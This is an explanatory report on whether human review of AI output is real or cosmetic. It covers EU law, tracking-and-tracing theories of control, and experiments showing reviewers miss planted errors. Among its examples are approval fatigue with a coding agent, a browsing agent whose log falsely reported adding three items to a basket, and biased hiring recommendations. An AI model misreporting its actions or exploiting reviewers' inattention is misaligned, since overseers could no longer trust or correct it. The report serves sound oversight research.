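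**When these duties apply.** Articles 14 and 26 of the Act were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026. Amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. In December 2026, a firm that says its recruitment system complies with Article 14 is describing preparations for a future duty, though Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

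### When reviewed text needs no AI label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

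The report Ruth's firm sent to its client did not need a label under this rule, because the firm did not publish it to inform the public. An AI-written article on the firm's website about how to spot a dangerous balcony might need one. The firm could avoid the label if Ruth reviewed the article and the firm took editorial responsibility for it.

The exemption applies only if both parts are met. It fails if the firm promises to answer for an article that nobody reviewed or controlled, or if Ruth checks the article carefully but nobody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Editorial responsibility can belong to a company, so readers may not be able to find out which individual checked the text.

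The Act does not define human review or editorial control, and Article 50(4) does not mention the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires. On a literal reading, a quick spelling check might count as a process of human review. But the exemption makes sense only if the review gives readers some protection in place of the label. A reviewer who checks the spelling in a sentence that states a load limit, but would have approved any number, does not provide that protection.

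"Editorial control" is even less clear. It might require an editor to decide whether to publish each article, or it might also cover a news site that publishes hundreds of AI-written articles a day under an editor's general rules, with nobody reading most of them. The Act presents control as an alternative to review, which supports the broader reading. But an editor who doesn't know what an article contains has little control over whether it misleads anyone.

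In December 2025 the European Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. Under the draft, publishers who rely on the exemption would record who holds editorial responsibility, what procedures and staff they use for review, when somebody approved the text, and which version they approved. These records are sensible, and keeping the approved version on record would show whether a publisher changed the text after the review. But none of them shows what the reviewer checked. Because the draft may change, publishers should work from the final code and the Commission's guidelines on Article 50.

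The exemption covers only text. A deepfake is a realistic AI-generated image or video that falsely appears authentic. If the firm added one showing a well-known local building losing its balconies, it would have to disclose the deepfake even if Ruth had reviewed it.

### The conditions a reviewer works in

These laws leave out much about how to make oversight work. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS gives practical advice and explains how people with formal powers end up unable to use them. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so failing to follow its advice is not in itself a breach of the law.

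It adopts four conditions from earlier research. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is trying to reduce the risks to the people affected.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who checked only the advisers' formal powers would have concluded that they had authority, and would have missed these obstacles to using it.

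Some reviewers have no formal power. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The external advisory group Ofqual had set up may have given useful advice, but it did not provide oversight because it could not change how the algorithm was applied.

The condition about intentions is harder to turn into a legal test. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used income data to detect supposed overpayments to welfare recipients, staff could in theory override the system and understood enough to do so. Many processed debt notices without proper review because management prioritised volume over accuracy. The EDPS also cites a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If Ruth's manager judges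 her by how quickly she clears applications, her training may make little difference to Tom.

How much time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement involved. It takes a moment to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but longer to decide whether it shows a driving offence. Similarly, Ruth can confirm in seconds that Tom's score is below 40, but she has to read his application to decide whether he could do the job.

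The paper suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. This would suit recruitment, where decisions are rarely urgent. If Ruth read Tom's application and wrote "interview" before the score appeared, the firm would have evidence that she had formed an independent view. If she later rejected him, the firm would also have to explain why. Training should include examples of the system's failures, so that reviewers learn what a wrong recommendation looks like.

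The EDPS accepts that reviewing a representative sample can help an organisation find errors and unfairness when it makes too many decisions to check them all. But the EDPS warns that these reviews usually happen after the decisions have taken effect and can miss errors in cases outside the sample. Sampling can improve a system, but it doesn't overcome the ICO's objection to spot checks.

High agreement between people and a system is a reason to investigate. An external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, though the officers may have agreed because the system was usually right. The EDPS wants organisations to presume that a process is automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to arrange oversight accordingly. This presumption goes further than current law,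 but the Amsterdam court also put the burden on the organisation that claims its reviewers make a difference.

### A checklist for legal oversight

A log can easily show that Ruth pressed "Reject" at 10:14. An organisation may have much more trouble showing what a reviewer saw and whether she could still intervene, as contributors point out in Phiri (2026), *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum. One of them, Royce Priem, argues that software has to capture these facts at the moment of the decision or they are lost. He is right about what was on the screen, but even a perfect recording of it would not show whether Ruth thought about what she saw.

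Below, the questions that can settle a claim most quickly come first. Observation here means watching reviewers work, questioning them about particular cases, or giving them a case with a known error.

| Question | What documents can prove | What only observation can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which rule applies? | The type of decision or publication, the system's stated purpose and the dates | Whether staff use the system for something else |
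| 2. Did a person act before the decision took effect? | The times of the recommendation, the approval and the resulting action | Usually nothing more, if the timestamps are reliable |
| 3. Did the review cover this particular decision? | A record for the case that names the reviewer and the version reviewed | Whether that person did the work or someone else used the account |
| 4. Could the reviewer change the outcome? | Written powers, working override controls and earlier reversals | Whether managers or targets discourage people from using them |
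| 5. Was the reviewer competent? | Qualifications and training | Whether the reviewer can explain an output and recognise a wrong one |
| 6. Did the reviewer consider the relevant information? | What the software displayed, which files the reviewer opened and any notes made at the time | Whether the reviewer understood the information and gave it any weight |
| 7. Was there enough time? | Workloads and the time spent on each case | Whether a competent person can do the necessary checks in that time |
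| 8. Would a wrong output have led to a different decision? | Errors the reviewer corrected in similar cases | How the reviewer responds to a wrong output now |

Which questions matter depends on the rule. A decision falls outside Article 22 only if the reviewer passes all of questions 2 to 7. For a high-risk system under the AI Act, the reviewer need not approve each output, so questions 4, 5 and 7 matter most, along with whether someone is monitoring the system. For the labelling exemption, the auditor must also ask who holds editorial responsibility.

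Question 8 is the test for cosmetic review. No statute uses that wording, but the question comes close to what the Amsterdam court wanted Uber to show. Documents can disprove a claim of oversight more easily than they can prove it. If the log shows that the firm emailed Tom his rejection at 10:13, a minute before Ruth pressed the button, the auditor can stop at question 2. If it shows that she opened his application and spent ten minutes on it, the auditor still has to ask her why she turned him down.

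## Using authorship tests to judge oversight

When the building regulator asks who checked the report, Ruth's firm may have no record except the edit history that helps it register copyright in her introduction. Authorship tests can't identify genuine oversight, because a reviewer can pass every copyright test without catching a single error, or catch every error without writing anything that copyright protects. A regulator can still use some of the reasoning behind the tests.

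### Authors, overseers, both and neither

*Designing Information in a Forest* (2026) is a theoretical computer science paper whose researchers were, by their own account, both authors and overseers. They created, wrote and proofread every proof, and pasted in no AI-generated sentences. They used two OpenAI models to explore other proofs, suggest references and proofread the manuscript. A model once confirmed that an approach they were considering would not work, so they tried to prove a negative result instead. The published theorem didn't depend on the model being right, because they built the proof themselves.

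A person can be an author without overseeing anything. A travel writer who rewrites an AI-drafted walking guide in her own prose is the author of the new sentences. But if she never checks whether the footbridge on the route still exists, she has not overseen the directions.

The reverse happened, at least for a while, with a paper posted on 23 November 2026. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gave a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows in direct proportion to the size of the network. Researchers already had a randomised method that was just as fast and a non-random one that was very nearly as fast, but in decades of trying nobody had found a non-random method that matched the randomised one.

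In a passage Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three credit the main ideas entirely to the AI model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They say they first verified the work carefully, then simplified and clarified it. This account is fairly credible because they could have claimed more credit for a famous result.

When the reviewers had verified the proof but not yet rewritten any of it, they had overseen the work of somebody else's system. Rewriting the proof could then have given them authorship of the new explanation, and with it the copyright in much of the text, even though they had contributed very few of the ideas.

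If Ruth only scrolls through the balcony report and presses "Approve", she is neither its author nor its overseer. The report may still be correct, but a correct output does not show that a person checked it. For example, the proof checker Lean certified OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture apparently before any human had understood it.

### A medical summary with two dangerous errors

Suppose an AI system summarises a patient's hospital records in 30 sentences for her family doctor. Twenty-eight are accurate, but the other two contain mistakes that could each kill her. One says she has no drug allergies, although her records describe a severe reaction to penicillin. The other says she takes methotrexate, an arthritis drug, every day, although her specialist prescribed it once a week.

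Reviewer A rewrites 25 sentences to make them clearer and misses both errors. Reviewer B changes only the two false sentences.

| Measure | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences changed | 25 of 30 (83%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| Errors caught | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Changes that corrected an error | 0 of 25 | 2 of 2 |

A hospital that judged oversight by the share of sentences edited would prefer reviewer A. Counting edited summaries wouldn't separate the two reviewers, because both changed this one, so each has an override rate of 100%.

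A may well have rewritten the false sentences without noticing that they were false. If she picked her 25 sentences at random, there is a 69% chance that she reworded both errors and a 98% chance that she reworded at least one. She might have changed "The patient is not allergic to any medicines" to "No known drug allergies", which is shorter but still false. A log of her edit to the allergy sentence would not prove that she checked it. An auditor would have to compare both versions with the patient's records.

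### Applying the authorship tests one at a time

Under the US control test, A could claim the sentences she rewrote if her changes were at least slightly creative, but B could claim nothing, because the correct dose is a fact and replacing "every day" with "once a week" takes no creativity. These results are sensible for copyright, but a hospital that used the same test to choose its reviewers would wrongly hire A over B, who corrected the dose.

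Someone who dictates a report word for word to software is its author, but her control over the wording doesn't guarantee that the page is accurate. If the software transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", someone has to read the page to catch the error.

Effort doesn't prove oversight, just as it doesn't earn copyright. A might spend three hours polishing sentences while B spends twenty minutes comparing them with the records. But a regulator can't ignore time altogether, as a registrar can, because checking takes at least some. If B had approved all 30 sentences in eight seconds, it would be hard to believe that she had compared them with anything.

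Direction and supervision do not make anyone an author, but they can be part of oversight. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues describe an AI agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group, sorting her mail, drafting routine replies and scheduling meetings. The agent would be of little use if she had to approve each action. They propose that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must hand a case to her, and later inspect what it did and revise the rules.

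None of that would make her the author of the agent's emails, but it could give her real influence over what the agent sends. Baum and colleagues present this as an addition to stepping in while a system runs. The inspection is essential because telling a system never to misstate an allergy does not show whether it has.

**Selection and acceptance.** Adopting an output does not make someone its author, because accepting it does not determine what it says. For the same reason, A's signature on the summary is no evidence that she controlled what it said about penicillin. Choosing among drafts is better evidence of oversight only if the reviewer chose for accuracy. If A picked the most readable of three summaries, all three might still contain the same wrong dose.

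People who accept AI output can overstate what they did without lying. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, describes scholars who compare themselves with an imaginary colleague who accepts everything a chatbot suggests. This lets them say they "didn't merely accept" its suggestions but evaluated and substantially revised them. A could sincerely say the same about the medical summary.

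The patent test of conception is little help because it concerns who had the idea, and a reviewer usually starts from an existing one. The medical journals' second criterion comes closer, but it wouldn't distinguish A from B, because A could meet it by drafting and B by reviewing the summary critically for important content.

STOC's video tests whether an author can explain the work, and a reviewer often needs the same understanding to recognise an error. But A could give a clear talk about a summary that she had never compared with the records. B could catch the wrong dose by comparing it with the prescription, without knowing how methotrexate works.

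### Naming the part that a claim covers

The most useful practice to borrow from copyright is the disclaimer, because it makes applicants say which part of the work is theirs. Some researchers now say which ideas are theirs. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) explains that, before using AI, its author had proved one result for networks in which every point is linked to every other. GPT-6 Astra then produced a proof for networks in general. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the work of putting the results into Lean, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the code and documentation after each session.

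The acknowledgement in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) is much less specific. It credits two models with helping to develop "some proofs" and with drafting and exposition, so a reader cannot tell which proofs the models worked on. The authors released Lean files for their shortest-path results, which help a reader check those results but don't show what the models contributed.

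An oversight claim needs to list the parts the reviewer checked rather than the parts she changed. B changed two sentences but may have checked all 30, which her edits would not show. A useful statement from her would be: "I compared every drug, dose and allergy with the hospital records. I did not check the family history." An auditor could test that, and the family doctor would know what still needed checking. "I reviewed and revised the summary" would be true of both reviewers, and the doctor would learn almost nothing from it.

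### What happens when edits count as proof

Suppose the hospital requires reviewers to change at least half of each summary to show that they are paying attention. B corrects the two false sentences, then has to alter 13 accurate ones. Each needless change takes time and could introduce a mistake. If she gets one in a hundred such changes wrong, she has about a 12% chance of adding at least one error. A already meets the target, so he has no reason to work differently.

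A perfect review of an accurate summary would fail, because the reviewer would have nothing to correct. The problem would get worse as the AI system improved. If it made half as many mistakes, reviewers would have fewer useful changes to make but would still have to edit 15 sentences. The records would also be harder to audit, since an auditor looking for B's correction to the methotrexate dose would have to find it among 14 other changes.

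Even if the hospital set no formal target, some reviewers would make extra edits after learning that a busy edit history impressed auditors. Rewarding reviewers for making few edits would be no better, because the easiest way to make none is to skip reading the summary.

### Asking what the reviewer would have done

Two more reviewers, C and D, each receive an accurate 30-sentence summary and approve it unchanged. C first compares every sentence with the patient's records, while D just scrolls down to the approval button. If the summary had contained a dangerous dose, C would have stopped it and D would have approved it.

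A better test of oversight is whether the reviewer would have acted differently had the output been wrong, which is the question that defines cosmetic review. An auditor would change the output and see whether the reviewer's decision changes. This reverses the examiner's check, which runs a prompt again to see whether the output changes. The tests differ because authorship depends on a person's influence on the output, while oversight also requires the output to influence what the person does.

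#### Responding to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used a similar idea to explain when people are morally responsible for their actions. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes their theory, in which a responsible person has "guidance control" over her action. This requires that the process leading to the action be able to recognise strong reasons to do something else and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. The process must also be her own, which it would not be if somebody had brainwashed her.

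Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, accept that she ought to go out, and still be unable to leave the house. A reviewer can also recognise a reason but be unable to act on it, as when she spots the wrong dose but signs because her manager forbids rejections. D fails earlier, since she never learns of any reason to reject.

#### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this theory to machines, starting with autonomous weapons. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control, since a person's whole task may be to press a button when a light comes on. Their first necessary condition for control, tracking, is that the system, including the people who operate it, must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons.

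They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrate it with a tennis match. You see Roger Federer serving for the match against Rafael Nadal in the Wimbledon final and switch off the television, sure that he has won. But the BBC was showing the previous year's final, because rain had stopped play while you were in the kitchen. Federer then wins this year's match too. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed the same if he had lost, so you didn't know that he had won.

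D's approval is like that belief. It happens to be correct, and it would have been the same if the summary had been deadly.

Nozick also requires that you would believe the claim if it were true. Similarly, a reviewer must be someone who would let a correct output stand. This excludes someone who rejects every summary. She would have stopped the one with two errors, but also C's accurate one, so no one can tell from her decisions which summaries are safe.

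Using tracking to judge a reviewer takes some adaptation, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were mainly concerned with moral reasons. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) similarly adapts the theory to control over knowledge in science. For the medical summary, the moral and factual reasons go together, since the reviewer should reject a false dose both because it is false and because it could kill the patient.

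A reviewer may also track the wrong thing. A's edits track clumsy prose, since she would have left a sentence alone if it had already been clear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. A reviewer might likewise catch many errors because the false sentences happened to be badly written. She would look competent until she missed a wrong dose in a well-written sentence.

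#### Tracing

A program could satisfy the tracking condition with hardly any human involvement. Suppose software compares every dose with the prescription and shows a red light when they differ, and a clerk presses "Reject" whenever the light comes on. The clerk's decisions would track wrong doses very well.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition, tracing, helps explain what is missing. According to Baum and colleagues, it requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understand its capabilities and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for what it does. In the hospital, somebody has to know that the software checks doses but not allergies. If that person is a pharmacist who monitors the software and can change or stop it, she is overseeing the doses, and the clerk's signature adds very little oversight.

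#### Making the question specific

An auditor can combine these ideas into two questions:

1. Given the way this reviewer worked, and the time, records and instructions she had, would she have noticed this kind of error and kept it from taking effect, while letting a correct output through?
2. Does she, or someone else the organisation can name, understand which errors the review cannot catch?

The first question keeps the reviewer's method fixed because otherwise D could say that she would have found a wrong dose if she had looked for one, which is probably true of anyone who can read a prescription. The question also covers what happens to the output. If B reported the wrong dose and the hospital's software sent the summary anyway, B would have acted differently but would not have had the power that oversight requires.

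### Objections to the counterfactual test

The question is how D actually worked, and an imagined scenario only helps to reveal that. Fischer and Ravizza say the same about responsibility, where such scenarios help to reveal a feature of the process that was actually operating. D's hospital could object that it is unfair to judge her on something that never happened, since the summary was accurate and the patient came to no harm. But her way of working could still be defective, just as a smoke alarm without a battery is defective even if the house never catches fire.

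A better objection is that "had the output been wrong" could refer to thousands of different errors. C might catch a wrong dose and miss a wrong date of birth. Fischer and Ravizza's "sufficiently broad range" of circumstances doesn't specify which errors to include. The auditor can often settle this from the reviewer's own claim. If C says that she checked drugs, doses and allergies, the auditor should ask about errors in those. If the hospital says only that she "reviewed" the summary, the auditor should include any error that could seriously harm the patient, since preventing such harm is presumably why the hospital has a review.

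It is harder to find out what a reviewer would have done than what she did. The auditor can see that C approved an accurate summary but not how she would have treated a false one. The theory did not originally come with a method for finding this out. *Meaningful human control* (2021) points out that nobody had yet described general system properties that would help people apply tracking and tracing in different settings.

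Records made during the review can provide indirect evidence. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, the online discussion about proving oversight, Mototsugu Shiraki proposes that a clinician record four things:

- the question she had to decide;
- what she was trying to protect;
- what she had the authority to do;
- why she reached her decision.

Shiraki warns that "clinical judgment" can justify almost any outcome in retrospect, and that a rationale that gives only the conclusion is just a label. A note from C saying she had compared the weekly methotrexate dose with the specialist's prescription would be much better evidence than the word "approved".

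But someone could write a convincing note without checking anything, or have a chatbot write it. Loi published documentation meant partly to show where the author had followed or overruled AI drafts. The paper discloses that AI models drafted this documentation too, under the author's direction. The record may still be accurate, but a detailed account of human judgement doesn't prove that a human exercised it.

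C's corrections to earlier summaries would be stronger evidence because they show how she responded to real errors. The most direct method is to place a known mistake (a seeded error) among real summaries and see whether she stops it.

A competent reviewer will sometimes miss a subtle error. The test allows for this, because Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness to reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody may have to set a reasonable threshold for reliability.

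Suppose that B catches 90% of dangerous errors and A catches 10%, and that missing one error does not affect the chance of missing another. If a summary contained two errors, B would miss both 1% of the time and A would miss both 81% of the time. If an auditor knew only that one of them had missed both, it was much more likely to be A. But B would still miss both errors in about ten out of a thousand such summaries, so one bad result is not enough to call her review cosmetic.

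How reliable a reviewer needs to be depends on how much harm a missed error could do. Catching 90% of spelling errors may be good enough, but missing one methotrexate error in ten could kill people. A hospital that needed a higher catch rate would have to improve the review, even if B was already doing her best.

Some errors cannot be found by a reviewer who has only the records. If the patient never told the hospital about her reaction to penicillin, C would find nothing wrong however carefully she compared the summary with the records. C's review would still be genuine for the errors that the records could reveal. But the hospital should say that she checked the summary against the records, not that she confirmed the patient had no allergies.

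An organisation could abuse this defence by calling every missed error subtle. An auditor can test that claim by giving the same output and records to other competent reviewers and counting how many find the mistake. A would have trouble using this defence, because the records she was supposed to check contradicted both false sentences.

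## What reviewers catch and miss

In experiments, reviewers miss many errors, including some they have the skill to catch. Several of these experiments plant known errors and measure the share that reviewers catch. These catch rates vary widely, and training and experience explain only part of the variation.

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most of these requests with an automated check.

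Users approve 97% of the requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each coding session, the vendor changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command.

143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

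Ordinary users might do better than the testers did, because the testers were not risking their own files and Anthropic was making a case for its own product. But many users don't look at the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, a much higher rate than when it asks them to approve the next small step. Some may have rejected a plan simply because they wanted something else, so the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors. The difference still suggests that people read a proposal more closely when it describes a whole task.

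### Doctors given wrong answers

Doctors have more training than the testers and more reason to be careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

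These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course didn't make them immune to automation bias, and because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the course helped.

The physician study also had no group working without AI, so the lower scores could partly reflect good advice that the physicians missed, as well as harm from the bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier experiment with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline for accuracy without AI. Wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

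In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, along with its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The average hides two opposite effects. The counts in the paper make it possible to separate the 736 decisions by whether CORA was right:

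| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

CORA was a good adviser because it was usually right, but the physicians were poor at overseeing it. When it was wrong, their initial answers were correct about half of the time and their final answers only about a third of the time. The improvement in the first row may slightly overstate how much CORA helped, because the physicians also got a second look at each question.

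By the same counts, CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, better than the physicians did with its help. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a randomised trial with 50 physicians, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't, a difference small enough to be chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

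Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (cited in Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). A team can fall short of that standard and still do better than the people would have done alone. The finding is also about average performance, whereas an overseer's main job is to deal with the cases the system gets wrong.

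Automation bias is much older than language models. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly (45.5%, compared with 82.3% when it was right).

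### Biased hiring recommendations

A wrong diagnosis is an error in a single case. Discrimination can be harder to see, because each decision may look reasonable by itself.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people online to screen job applicants. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. The researchers made four of the applicants about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was unsuitable and was included to check whether participants were paying attention.

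Without AI, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When a simulated AI system recommended only white or only non-white applicants for well-paid jobs, about 90% of participants' selections favoured the recommended group. When the system's bias was milder, participants' choices matched it almost exactly. Even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted their choices in several conditions.

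The participants were not recruiters, and the experiment made it easy to follow the system because the four applicants were equally qualified, so nobody had to pick a worse one. But the experiment also shows why reviewing one case at a time can fail. If Ruth looks only at Tom's application, she can't tell that the system scores everyone from Tom's background lower. To see that, somebody has to compare the results for many applicants.

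Professionals in another experiment deferred to the AI far less, but it made little difference. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had and paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed.

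Even when the system clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, but they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Participants without AI favoured women. The fair system removed that preference, and the discriminatory system turned it into discrimination against women.

The participants rejected many recommendations but didn't target the discriminatory ones, so an employer who looked only at the override rate would have thought they were excellent overseers. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

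### Reviewing AI-written code

In 14 coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems that the instructions hadn't mentioned, even though programmers can test an output by running it. One noticed that the code accepted any user ID sent with a request without checking it, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI system about further security concerns, and it named some. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were happy with code with unresolved problems.

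Using an AI system may also make people more confident in bad code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a study by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people oversee a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes had a silent defect but passed every check participants could see. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many of them did check the code, but they ran general tests that could not have exposed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

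Reviewers can also reject output for bad reasons. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. After each choice, the researchers told participants that a human had written one fix and an AI model the other, although AI models had written both. Most participants ignored these labels, but there were signs that participants tended to switch to the fix labeled as human-written. A reviewer who rejects code because of its label overrides the model without having found anything wrong with the code.

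### Why errors get through

**Errors are rare.** Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned that reading them rarely changes anything. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment fits this explanation, though tired testers would produce the same pattern. If habit is the cause, making a system more reliable could lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

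**Reviewers are short of time.** Wilson and colleagues chose their four-minute limit to resemble real recruitment, but gave nobody longer, so their experiment can't show how much the limit mattered. There is better evidence that review takes more time than organisations expect. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per proposed change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. A hospital that bought GPT-4 to save time might not get those better decisions.

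**Wrong outputs look well supported.** When Chanda's physicians had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases where none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the support themselves, the harder questions may have ended up among the cases that seemed supported.

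A description of how the system reached its answer can have a similar effect. In three studies of a web-browsing agent, with 12 people each, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping basket, when the basket contained two.

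It is less clear whether fluent writing is itself to blame. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

**Reviewers see the machine's answer first** and may look for reasons to agree with it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. Deciding first is only a partial remedy. Chanda's physicians all wrote down an answer first, yet they gave up a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA disagreed and was wrong. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

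*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

**People who only review may gradually forget how to do the work.** Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they would also be less able to notice when the AI missed something.

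One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that her coding skills were "getting rusty" because she generated everything with AI. But people don't always notice the loss. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of office work in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

### When review worked better

A second trial shows that a well-placed warning can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases, and ChatGPT's recommendations contained serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, whose colour depended on the average rating from three AI models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

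The lights showed physicians which recommendations deserved more scrutiny, so they didn't have to be equally suspicious of all six. But the trial can't show whether physicians looked harder at those cases or just followed the lights. To find out, researchers would have to give some of the wrong recommendations a green light.

Failed tests also alerted the programmers who caught visible defects. Chanda's physicians had a different warning. They had already written down their own answers, so when CORA's answer differed, they knew that at least one of the two was wrong. They corrected 110 of their own errors but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

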